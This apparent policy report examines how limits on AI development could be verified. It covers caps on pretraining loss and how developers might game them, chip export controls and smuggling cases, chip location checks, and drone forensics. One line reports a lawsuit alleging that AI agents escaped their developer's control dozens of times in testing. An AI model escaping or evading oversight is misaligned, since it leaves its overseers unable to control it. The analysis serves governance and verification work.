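OpenAI has suggested a limit that does not require counting chips or operations. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

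To measure loss, a developer gives a model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be.

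The time left to agree on a limit may be short. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months instead of almost three years.

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but he had three objections to a limit based on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the test. A cap would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, with ability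 scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress made in that time.

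In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on loss would miss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, or for companies trying to work around a cap.

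The objection about gaming is harder to measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, so it would comply with any cap, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but catching subtler ones would require reading the company's training code and data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also note that Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance. They support his proposal as a start, but prefer other ways of slowing down, including the compute scheme that Larsen helped to write.

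Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90 and the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. But each company also measures loss on its own private code, so for now, according to Kaplan, only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily.

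### Developers out of reach

All these checks take much more work as the number of developers grows. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Repeating that at the five leading developers would take less than three person-years, but at a thousand small ones it would take more than 500, even if all of them granted access.

The location of developers matters as well as their number. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing. The state would have much more trouble pursuing a laboratory in Beijing. The EU's law covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and the EU can fine them or shut them out of the market, but a military project with nothing to sell there has no reason to register.

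A cap on a few companies could even help developers outside it. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers who stop training at an agreed loss would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If those methods leaked or were stolen, a developer outside the agreement could apply them immediately.

Small teams fall below the thresholds. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of the EU's compute threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Outsiders can still test a model once its developer publishes the weights, and Ivanov measured the loss of 19 such models without any company's help. This would work for any number of developers, but only after the model is public.

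People who modify a downloaded model are the least likely to be covered by these laws. SB 53 applies to developers based on the compute they have used themselves. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, while reaching the threshold for a model of 10^25 FLOP would take about 17 years on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

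## Export controls on AI chips and on drone parts compared

People who train models beyond the reach of any auditor still need chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. Over the same period, the United States and its allies have tried to keep ordinary electronics out of Russian drones. Only a few companies make the AI chips, while anyone can buy the drone parts, so comparing the two efforts gives some idea of how much concentrated supply helps enforcement.

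### The rules on AI chips

American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The government considers applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case, and Congress is close to banning sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt.

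The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

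12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

In 90 days, 760 H100s could do a training run of about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took. They draw under a megawatt, so satellite images are unlikely to reveal them. The American government therefore depends on data-centre operators to know who their customers are and to disclose it. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the rule is likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand.

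The same rule removed a January 2025 control on exporting model weights. Within months of introducing that control, the government had announced that it would not enforce it.

### How many chips got through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, without a range.

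If the average smuggled chip was as fast as an H100, 450,000 of them would be about 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is a small amount of smuggling for a trade of this size, but it is still a large problem for a verifier because the chips, if gathered in one place, could do 14 training runs at once, each using 10^26 FLOP over 90 days.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over part of this trade, involving at least $2.5 billion of servers. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Fake equipment can easily fool an inspector who only counts boxes. Shavit's scheme for data centres would make such deception harder, because inspectors would read each chip's serial number and log.

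Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) describes four more cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, in which eleven people have been charged and two have pleaded guilty so far. The method was much the same each time. A front company, in one case a Florida firm with "Realtor" in its name, bought the hardware legally in the United States. The paperwork listed a buyer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that some of the goods had new labels.

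The Super Micro case and these four involve about $3.5 billion of hardware. At roughly $31,000 per chip, the price of an H100 in mid-2025, that sum would buy about 110,000 chips, or a quarter of the 450,000. The comparison is rough because most of the charges are unproven and prices varied.

In October 2026 the owner of a Californian technology company was arrested on accusations of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Taiwan has reportedly indicted Nvidia employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026).

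The largest reported flow came from Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to the Chinese company Inspur, and involved no smuggling. The United States put Inspur on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2023, but the list applies only to the companies named on it, and Aivres was not one of them. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, relays a September 2026 New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers. The November rule tries to deal with such arrangements by taking into account where a customer's ultimate parent company is based.

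China's own government has also kept chips out. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is more than the estimated number smuggled in two years. An estimate of China's working compute based on export figures would be badly wrong, at least until Beijing approved the imports.

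### Locating a chip by signal delay

Several proposals would make smuggling harder by having chips report where they are. The usual proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A satellite positioning receiver would work poorly because satellite signals are easy to fake and often don't reach indoors.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

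maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres from a server for each millisecond a message takes to go there and back. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia and receives a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

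A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another machine. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip has been moved, since a busy network also delays replies from chips that haven't. Timing the replies to several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

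Location verification for AI chips is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it would be little use for confirming that the chip is still in the building its owner declared. Well-resourced adversaries might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

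Signal delay doesn't show who is using a chip. Servers that stay in Southeast Asia but serve Chinese customers, like those from Aivres, would pass every location check.

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses signal delay and other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. The company gave no start date and did not say what would happen to customers that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Blackwell chips and the generation after them, so the software can't provide them for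 the H100s and H200s that smugglers have already moved.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. The version described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) allows three methods: inspecting facilities, relying on companies' own statements, or timing signals. These methods differ greatly in strength. Relying on companies' statements, for example, would have done little about the front companies in the smuggling cases.

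The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that it can do so for newer chips.

The bill isn't yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed attaching it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His approval was the last the sponsors needed for that step. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

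### Parts recovered from drones in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones, first bought from Iran and later built in Russia. When one crashes or is shot down, investigators can take it apart and read the markings on its components.

In late 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, examined Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine. It documented more than 500 components from over 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States had made 82% of the components. Ukrainian intelligence identified 52 parts in one Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, and found that 13 American companies had made 40 of them.

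The brand name on a chip doesn't show who sold it to Iran or Russia. Most of these components are cheap, general-purpose electronics. Manufacturers sell them in large batches to distributors, who resell them to smaller traders, and by then the manufacturer has usually lost track of the parts. In 2024 a US Senate committee investigated four American chip companies whose products kept appearing in Russian weapons, and it criticised their weak oversight of distributors.

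Customs records show more about the routes than the wreckage does. The Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts analysed them in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) and found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. These are items, mostly electronics, that the sanctioning countries consider most important for Russian weapons. Companies based in those countries made about 44% of the goods by value. Many of the goods reached Russia through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The figures cover parts for all weapons and some civilian uses, so they can't show how many went into drones.

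Sanctions made controlled goods more expensive for Russia. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of these goods by an average of 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9% for other countries. Buyers, especially governments at war, can afford such an increase on a weapon whose electronics cost a few thousand dollars.

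The evidence of delay is weaker. The Washington Post reported in August 2023, based on leaked documents, that Russia's main factory for Shahed-type drones was at least a month behind schedule. The documents don't establish that missing parts caused the delay, and the factory later made up the time. It had planned to build 6,000 drones by September 2025. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that it reached that number about a year early and by August 2025 was making more than 5,500 a month. The source also said that the cost per drone had fallen to about $70,000, from the roughly $200,000 Russia paid in 2022. Much of that fall came from building the drones in Russia, so it doesn't prove that sanctions had no effect on cost.

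Even the engine, the most distinctive part of a drone, proved hard to block. In October 2024, the United States sanctioned a Chinese company that made engines for the Garpiya, another Russian long-range drone. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a different Chinese company had begun shipping the engines, labeled as industrial refrigeration units in the paperwork. The Garpiya's manufacturer built about 2,000 of the drones in 2024 and had a contract for more than 6,000 in 2025.

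Russian output of both drones grew severalfold while the controls were in force. Production might have been higher still without sanctions, but there is no unsanctioned Russia to compare it with.

Smaller drones are cheaper still. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, estimates that a basic attack drone costs about $500, and that a module that lets it follow a target after losing contact with its pilot costs about the same. He argues that the sanctions on Russia have shown that such parts are too widely available for anyone to prevent mass production. He gives no figures for this, but the customs records are consistent with his claim.

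### The two records side by side

The table compares the two products on five measures that affect enforcement.

| Measure | AI chips | Drone parts |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few designers, with TSMC making most of the chips | More than 70 for the parts in a handful of Iranian drones |
| Price per item | About $31,000 for an H100 in mid-2025 | A few dollars for many chips; about $500 for a targeting module |
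| Resellers | Server makers, cloud companies and brokers; no public count | Distributors, traders and online shops; no public count |
| Substitutes | Chinese chips that use more power; renting abroad | Similar parts from other makers, many of them Chinese |
| Traceability | Serial numbers; signed location reports on the newest chips | Batch marks on some parts; no lasting identity for the whole drone |

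The chip controls appear to have reduced supply far more than the controls on drone parts. Before the United States tightened its chip rules in late 2023, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue from China and a few other affected countries. By Epoch AI's estimate, Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5.4%. Adding 450,000 smuggled chips raises this to 7.7%. Revenue and computing power are different measures, and neither figure includes rented chips, but the gap between the revenue share and the computing share is much wider than the 10% fall in Russia's imports of battlefield goods.

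Concentration explains part of this, mainly through price and substitutes. A smuggler equipping a large AI data centre has to move hundreds of millions of dollars of heavy servers, which leaves invoices, bank transfers and shipping records for prosecutors to find, whereas a useful shipment of drone chips fits in a suitcase. If one supplier of a motor or a common processor refuses to sell, another usually makes something close enough, but China's best substitutes for Nvidia's chips need more than twice as much electricity for the same work.

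The number of resellers seems to matter less than expected, since the smugglers needed only a front company and a broker or two to obtain AI chips. Very few factories make these chips, but control at the factory ended with the first legal sale. Having few producers therefore helps only if somebody tracks the product after that sale, for example with a chip register.

Production of drone parts can be concentrated too. Many companies make them, but a large share of those companies are in China. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, then the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. A control on common parts can therefore hurt a buyer that has built its product around one supplier, at least for some months.

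The clearest difference is that AI chips are easier to trace than drones. An AI chip keeps its serial number for life, and replacing the chip means buying another one. Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, points out that a drone has no such permanent identifier. Investigators can trace a Kalashnikov rifle for decades through the number on its receiver, the central part of the gun, but a drone's owner can replace the frame, flight controller, radio and software one after another.

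Ginn adds that sellers rarely transfer a drone as a finished weapon. Someone can lawfully buy the motors, batteries and processors from separate suppliers and assemble them later, so the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates transfers of identifiable weapons, rarely applies. He suggests tracing drones by combining serial numbers with software records, purchase histories and communications data. That might help police work backwards from a captured drone, but an inspector could not use it to count a country's drones.

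### Denying an opponent and checking a partner

Export controls aim to keep a product from an opponent who hasn't agreed to go without it, while verification checks whether a party is keeping to a limit it has accepted. The failure of export controls therefore doesn't prove that verification would fail.

The main reason is that a treaty would bind the receiving government, while export controls do not. American law forbids the sale of certain chips to Chinese companies, but a company in China that runs them may not be breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government has no duty to help American officials find them. Under a treaty that required a chip register, China would have agreed to declare such chips and admit inspectors. A company that hid them would then be hiding them from its own government too, unless the government was part of the deception.

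Export controls and verification also have different standards of success. If prosecutors discover a shipment a year after it reached China, export controls have failed, because the buyer has the chips. A verifier would still have detected a violation, perhaps early enough if the chips had not yet done much training. Catching a quarter of illegal shipments would be a poor result for export controls. But if a state planned ten separate shipments and each had an independent 25% chance of discovery, a verifier would have about a 94% chance of discovering at least one.

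Smuggling still matters for verification, partly because it would make a future agreement harder to start. Because of front companies and false labels, hundreds of thousands of chips can no longer be traced from the factory. Whoever compiles a register would have to find those chips or rely on their owners to declare them, and owners who broke American law to get them would want an amnesty first. Denying China chips for years also gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, whose output American officials can't count at the factory.

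Drones present a different problem because even a complete and accurate record of parts would not show an inspector which finished drones could choose their own targets. If a state that had agreed to limits on autonomous weapons opened its purchase records, they would list motors, cameras and processors that also go into farm drones and toys.

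## What drones in use reveal to an inspector

Purchase records can't show who chooses a drone's targets, so an inspector would have to learn that from the drones themselves. The inspector could count them, visit the factories that build them, or examine ones that have flown in combat. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how much each method reveals, because both sides build and lose cheap drones by the million.

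### How many there are

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine produced 800,000 drones of all types in 2023 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reports that about 3 million of the 2025 total were FPV drones.

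Figures for 2026 vary more. In January the government planned to make 7 million drones. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) estimated 8 million to 9 million for FPV drones alone.

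Russia publishes no detailed figures on drone production (The Moscow Times, 2026). Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff had said a similar figure was 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026), which implies about 4 million in 2025. One Russian official said industry could make 15 million drones of all types a year (www1.ru, *Russia is capable of producing about 15 million drones annually*, 2026). Another said in June that companies could supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day (TASS), or about 5.5 million a year.

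These figures mix plans, capacity and actual output, and officials on both sides have reasons to report large numbers. An inspector with only public statements would not know Russia's annual output to within a million drones.

China dominates the civilian drone market. The Chinese company DJI reportedly has about 90% of world sales of small commercial drones, according to CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*. China exported 3.29 million drones in the first nine months of 2025, 46% more than a year earlier, according to UIBE Digital Economy Lab's *中国无人驾驶航空器贸易月度监测报告* (2025). These exports were worth $2.1 billion, or about $640 per drone.

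Nobody publishes a count of China's military drones. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reports that the government had ordered almost a million, but the figure comes from one manufacturer's representative. Even the civilian counts differ. Xinhua (2026) reports that the industry ministry had registered 5.29 million drones and other low-altitude craft by the end of 2025. *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) reports that the aviation regulator counted 3.29 million registered drones. The two registers probably cover different things.

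Drones also have many makers. More than 160 companies build FPV drones in Ukraine, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, counted 107 new companies in Ukraine's drone industry in the first four months of 2025. China's industry ministry had 1,081 companies on its register.

Price is no obstacle to adding guidance software. At Choussat's figure of $500 per targeting module, equipping all 4 million drones Ukraine made in 2025 would have cost about $2 billion. In October 2026, the European Union sent Ukraine $1.4 billion for drones and missiles in a single payment (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

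### What a factory visit would miss

An outsider can learn a good deal about a large drone factory. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked plans by Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to expand a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. It reports that the expansion could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type long-range drones by 78% by 2029. *Росія планує різко збільшити виробництво ударних дронів* (2026) adds that satellite images from May to July 2026 show workers clearing the land. The weapons analyst David Albright estimated that Russia could build another 28,000 drones a year from the planned annual output of 500 tonnes of fibre.

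A verifier would reason this way about missiles, and the reasoning works for drone bodies, but it gives no information about software. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) argues that traditional arms control watches production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials, equipment and skills. A simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming. An inspector could watch a drone leave the factory as a piloted aircraft, and its owner could install different software the next day.

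The owner can also add hardware. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a small Chinese company that advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for a common size of drone. Hosford found it hard to tell civilian from military products at the trade exhibitions he studied.

Registering drones doesn't solve this either. Since May 2026, a civilian drone in China won't switch on until its owner has given their identity, the drone's serial number and its intended use, according to Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025). The drone must also identify itself throughout each flight. Such a rule is easier to enforce because one company, DJI, writes the software for so many civilian drones. But a drone can broadcast its correct serial number and position while its own software picks a target. Armies that assemble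 drones from parts can also leave the transmitter out.

### From remote control to choosing a target

"Autonomous" covers several ways of dividing decisions between a person and a machine. The table sorts them by who makes the decision that matters for a rule on autonomous weapons.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot | Keeps the drone stable |
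| Computer-aided final approach | The pilot | Follows the chosen target over the last stretch, even if the pilot loses contact |
| Supervised selection | The software, though a person can cancel | Chooses and attacks unless someone intervenes |
| Full target selection | The software | Chooses and attacks with nobody involved |

Choussat reports that people still pilot most small drones in Ukraine, but software often takes over for the final approach. Radio jamming encourages this because a drone that can finish its flight alone no longer needs the radio link to its pilot. He thinks people still choose the targets because software can't reliably tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, or a decoy from a real vehicle.

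Arrangements for human control differ much less inside the drone than they do on paper. To follow a target, a drone needs a camera, a processor and a program that keeps one object in view. A pilot or another program can choose the object. The same drone could wait for a person to approve the choice or proceed without approval. Kallenborn points out that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on an otherwise remotely operated weapon.

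A demonstration proves little. A government could show inspectors a drone set to require permission before every attack, but the inspectors would learn only how that drone behaves with that setting.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack shows how hard it is to establish which setting someone used. In March 2021, UN investigators reported that drones in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, and named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as one of the weapons involved. Ismail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but, as Kallenborn notes, acknowledged that Turkish drones could carry such technology.

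The wording of the UN report is consistent with both versions. "Remotely" could mean that a distant operator guided the attack or only that the weapon struck from far away. The same sentence covered ordinary armed drones and other munitions, without stating which weapon attacked whom. The investigators described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link, but that capability doesn't establish how it was used.

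The dispute was about one decision during one attack, and wreckage would not have settled it. Parts of a Kargu-2 can show that the model was in Libya, and both sides already agreed that Turkish companies had the technology. Evidence of the decision would have been in the drone's memory or with its operators, who were fighting a war and had no duty to hand it over.

### What investigators can learn from a wreck

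Kallenborn proposes developing forensic methods for drones already used. Armies expect to lose cheap drones in large numbers, and Choussat writes that 75% of some types never reach their targets, so investigators should have many drones to examine.

A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude readings, photographs and video. A log that records an operator marking a vehicle just before impact is good evidence of human choice. A missing command is harder to interpret, because the pilot may have chosen the target before jamming cut the link, or the drone may not log commands. Investigators can compare a commercial drone's software with known copies, but they have no such reference for most military models. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

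The hardware gives other clues. Kallenborn regards a drone's inability to receive remote commands as strong evidence that it operates autonomously. Investigators would have to check for a cable as well as a radio, since many FPV drones in Ukraine receive the pilot's commands through a fibre-optic cable up to 40 kilometres long. If a drone has neither, its owner may still have programmed it to fly to fixed coordinates rather than to choose a target. Kallenborn notes that arms controllers have shown little concern about that kind of autonomy.

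Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not act autonomously, which seems too strong. An ordinary processor can run a small recognition program, and weapons that home in on radar signals selected targets on their own long before AI chips existed. The presence of an AI chip is even weaker evidence of autonomy, as he says, because the same chip can guide the final approach to a target that a person chose.

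The two hardware tests work best on the simplest drones. Disputes are most likely over drones that have both a video link and a target-following module. Such a drone has a way to receive commands and a processor that can recognise objects, so neither test can show whether a person or the software chose its target.

Large numbers of wrecks would help if investigators could read them. Suppose a state lets 1% of its drones choose their own targets. If investigators recover 300 at random and can read all their logs, the chance of finding at least one such drone is

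1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If inspectors can read only one log in ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Real samples are also far from random, because drones that destroy themselves or explode on their targets leave less behind. A state that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would put its best self-destruct devices on the drones that carry them out.

The army that shot a drone down usually holds the wreck, and it has a reason to accuse the other side. A neutral laboratory would have to know who handled the drone and whether anyone could have altered its memory. Chemical weapons inspectors face the same problem with samples, but a nerve agent is much harder to fake than a log entry.

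### What witnesses and sensors can learn from an attack

Investigators may get some evidence without recovering a drone. Software can react faster than people, who need about a quarter of a second to respond to something they see and longer to decide what it is. Kallenborn suggests that sensors might pick up the difference. The sensors would have to be in place before the attack, and the analyst would need to know when the target first came into the drone's view. A very quick turn toward a target might also come from software following one that a person had already chosen. An autonomous drone could be programmed to wait a second before turning, to avoid suspicion.

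The number of drones in an attack is another clue. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that individual operators control each drone when hundreds attack together, though the drones might be following preprogrammed routes. He suggests watching whether they change course when something unexpected happens, since a drone on a fixed route would not.

But hundreds of drones can have hundreds of pilots. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* reports that Russia's drone forces already had 80,000 members and were planned to reach 165,500 in 2026. If only one in ten of the 80,000 flew drones, Russia would have 8,000 pilots. An investigator who counts the drones in an attack therefore learns little without some idea of how many operators were on duty.

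One person may also supervise many drones. Hosford reports that CETC, a Chinese state electronics company, claims one operator can control 96. An operator who spent ten seconds approving each target would need 16 minutes to approve 96 targets. If a coordinated attack on that many targets took one minute, that would suggest nobody had checked every target. The timing would not show whether the operator had chosen a group of targets beforehand. In a state television video, the company's engineers also said the drones could operate "entirely on their own", which makes the claim of human control harder to interpret.

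Kallenborn would add intercepted orders, military doctrine and training records, since an army has to teach soldiers how to use an autonomous weapon. None of these clues is conclusive alone. He hopes investigators could expose the worst cases and help establish norms, but he does not expect forensics to deter all violations. For now, the methods are much better at showing what a drone could do than what it did. A trustworthy record of each human decision would be better evidence than any of these clues.

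### Can anyone restrict production?

Choussat is more pessimistic about control before use. Besides parts being easy to get, he notes that the designs are simple and the drones have legitimate uses, so there is no obvious stage at which to stop a forbidden one. Even if some countries cut off another, Russia or China might still supply it.

The supply chain for drone parts relies heavily on China. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* finds that nearly every drone on both sides in Ukraine contains Chinese materials or components. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, describes a similar dependence on Chinese magnets, motors and sensors, though other producers are slowly emerging. Final assembly has spread much further, and ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* reports that Ukraine now assembles 99% of its drones at home.

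China could therefore restrict supplies to other buyers, as it did to Skydio. But it could not use magnets and motors to stop autonomous drones while allowing piloted ones, because both need the same parts. Choussat's conclusion holds for a rule about autonomy, even if he underestimates how much a major supplier could limit the total number of drones.

His estimate of the threat is easier to dispute. He expects cheap autonomous drones to become weapons of mass destruction that weak states could use to threaten cities and that terrorists might eventually obtain. He thinks the technologies are ready or nearly ready and only need to be combined, but combining them may be the hard part. A system that performs each task in a demonstration can still fail when it must do them all at once in an unfamiliar place, and fixing those failures takes repeated tests that a small secret group would struggle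 to hide.

Terrorists also have simpler ways to kill people indiscriminately, and most groups have neither the skills nor the organisation for a large technical project. Choussat's figure for drones that never reach their targets suggests that a group could have many drones and still fail to carry out a successful attack. He does not estimate how likely any group is to build such a weapon.

He can reasonably reply that such groups would not have to develop anything if armies had already made the drones in bulk. There is some evidence that drones from wars reach criminals. Ginn reports that an Italian prosecutor warned in July 2026 that mafia groups were buying drones from the black market created by the war in Ukraine. These drones were not necessarily autonomous, but a smuggler could move autonomous ones in the same way.

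Governments would have reason to worry about verification even if the drones turned out to be much less dangerous than Choussat fears, because production would still be hard to restrict. He nevertheless recommends trying to prevent their spread, arguing that such policies work only before a threat has materialised.

### General-purpose robots

Robots that can do many kinds of work raise a similar problem, but there is much less evidence about them. China made 18.6 million service robots in 2025, 16% more than the year before, and 773,000 industrial robots, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Many of the service robots are probably simple household machines such as vacuum cleaners, and the total doesn't show how many could do a new task if given new software.

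A robot that survives its task may keep its logs intact, which would give investigators more evidence than a crashed drone. But the hardware tests would be almost useless, because a general-purpose robot needs a radio and a capable processor for its ordinary work.

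## Proposals for verifying rules on autonomous weapons

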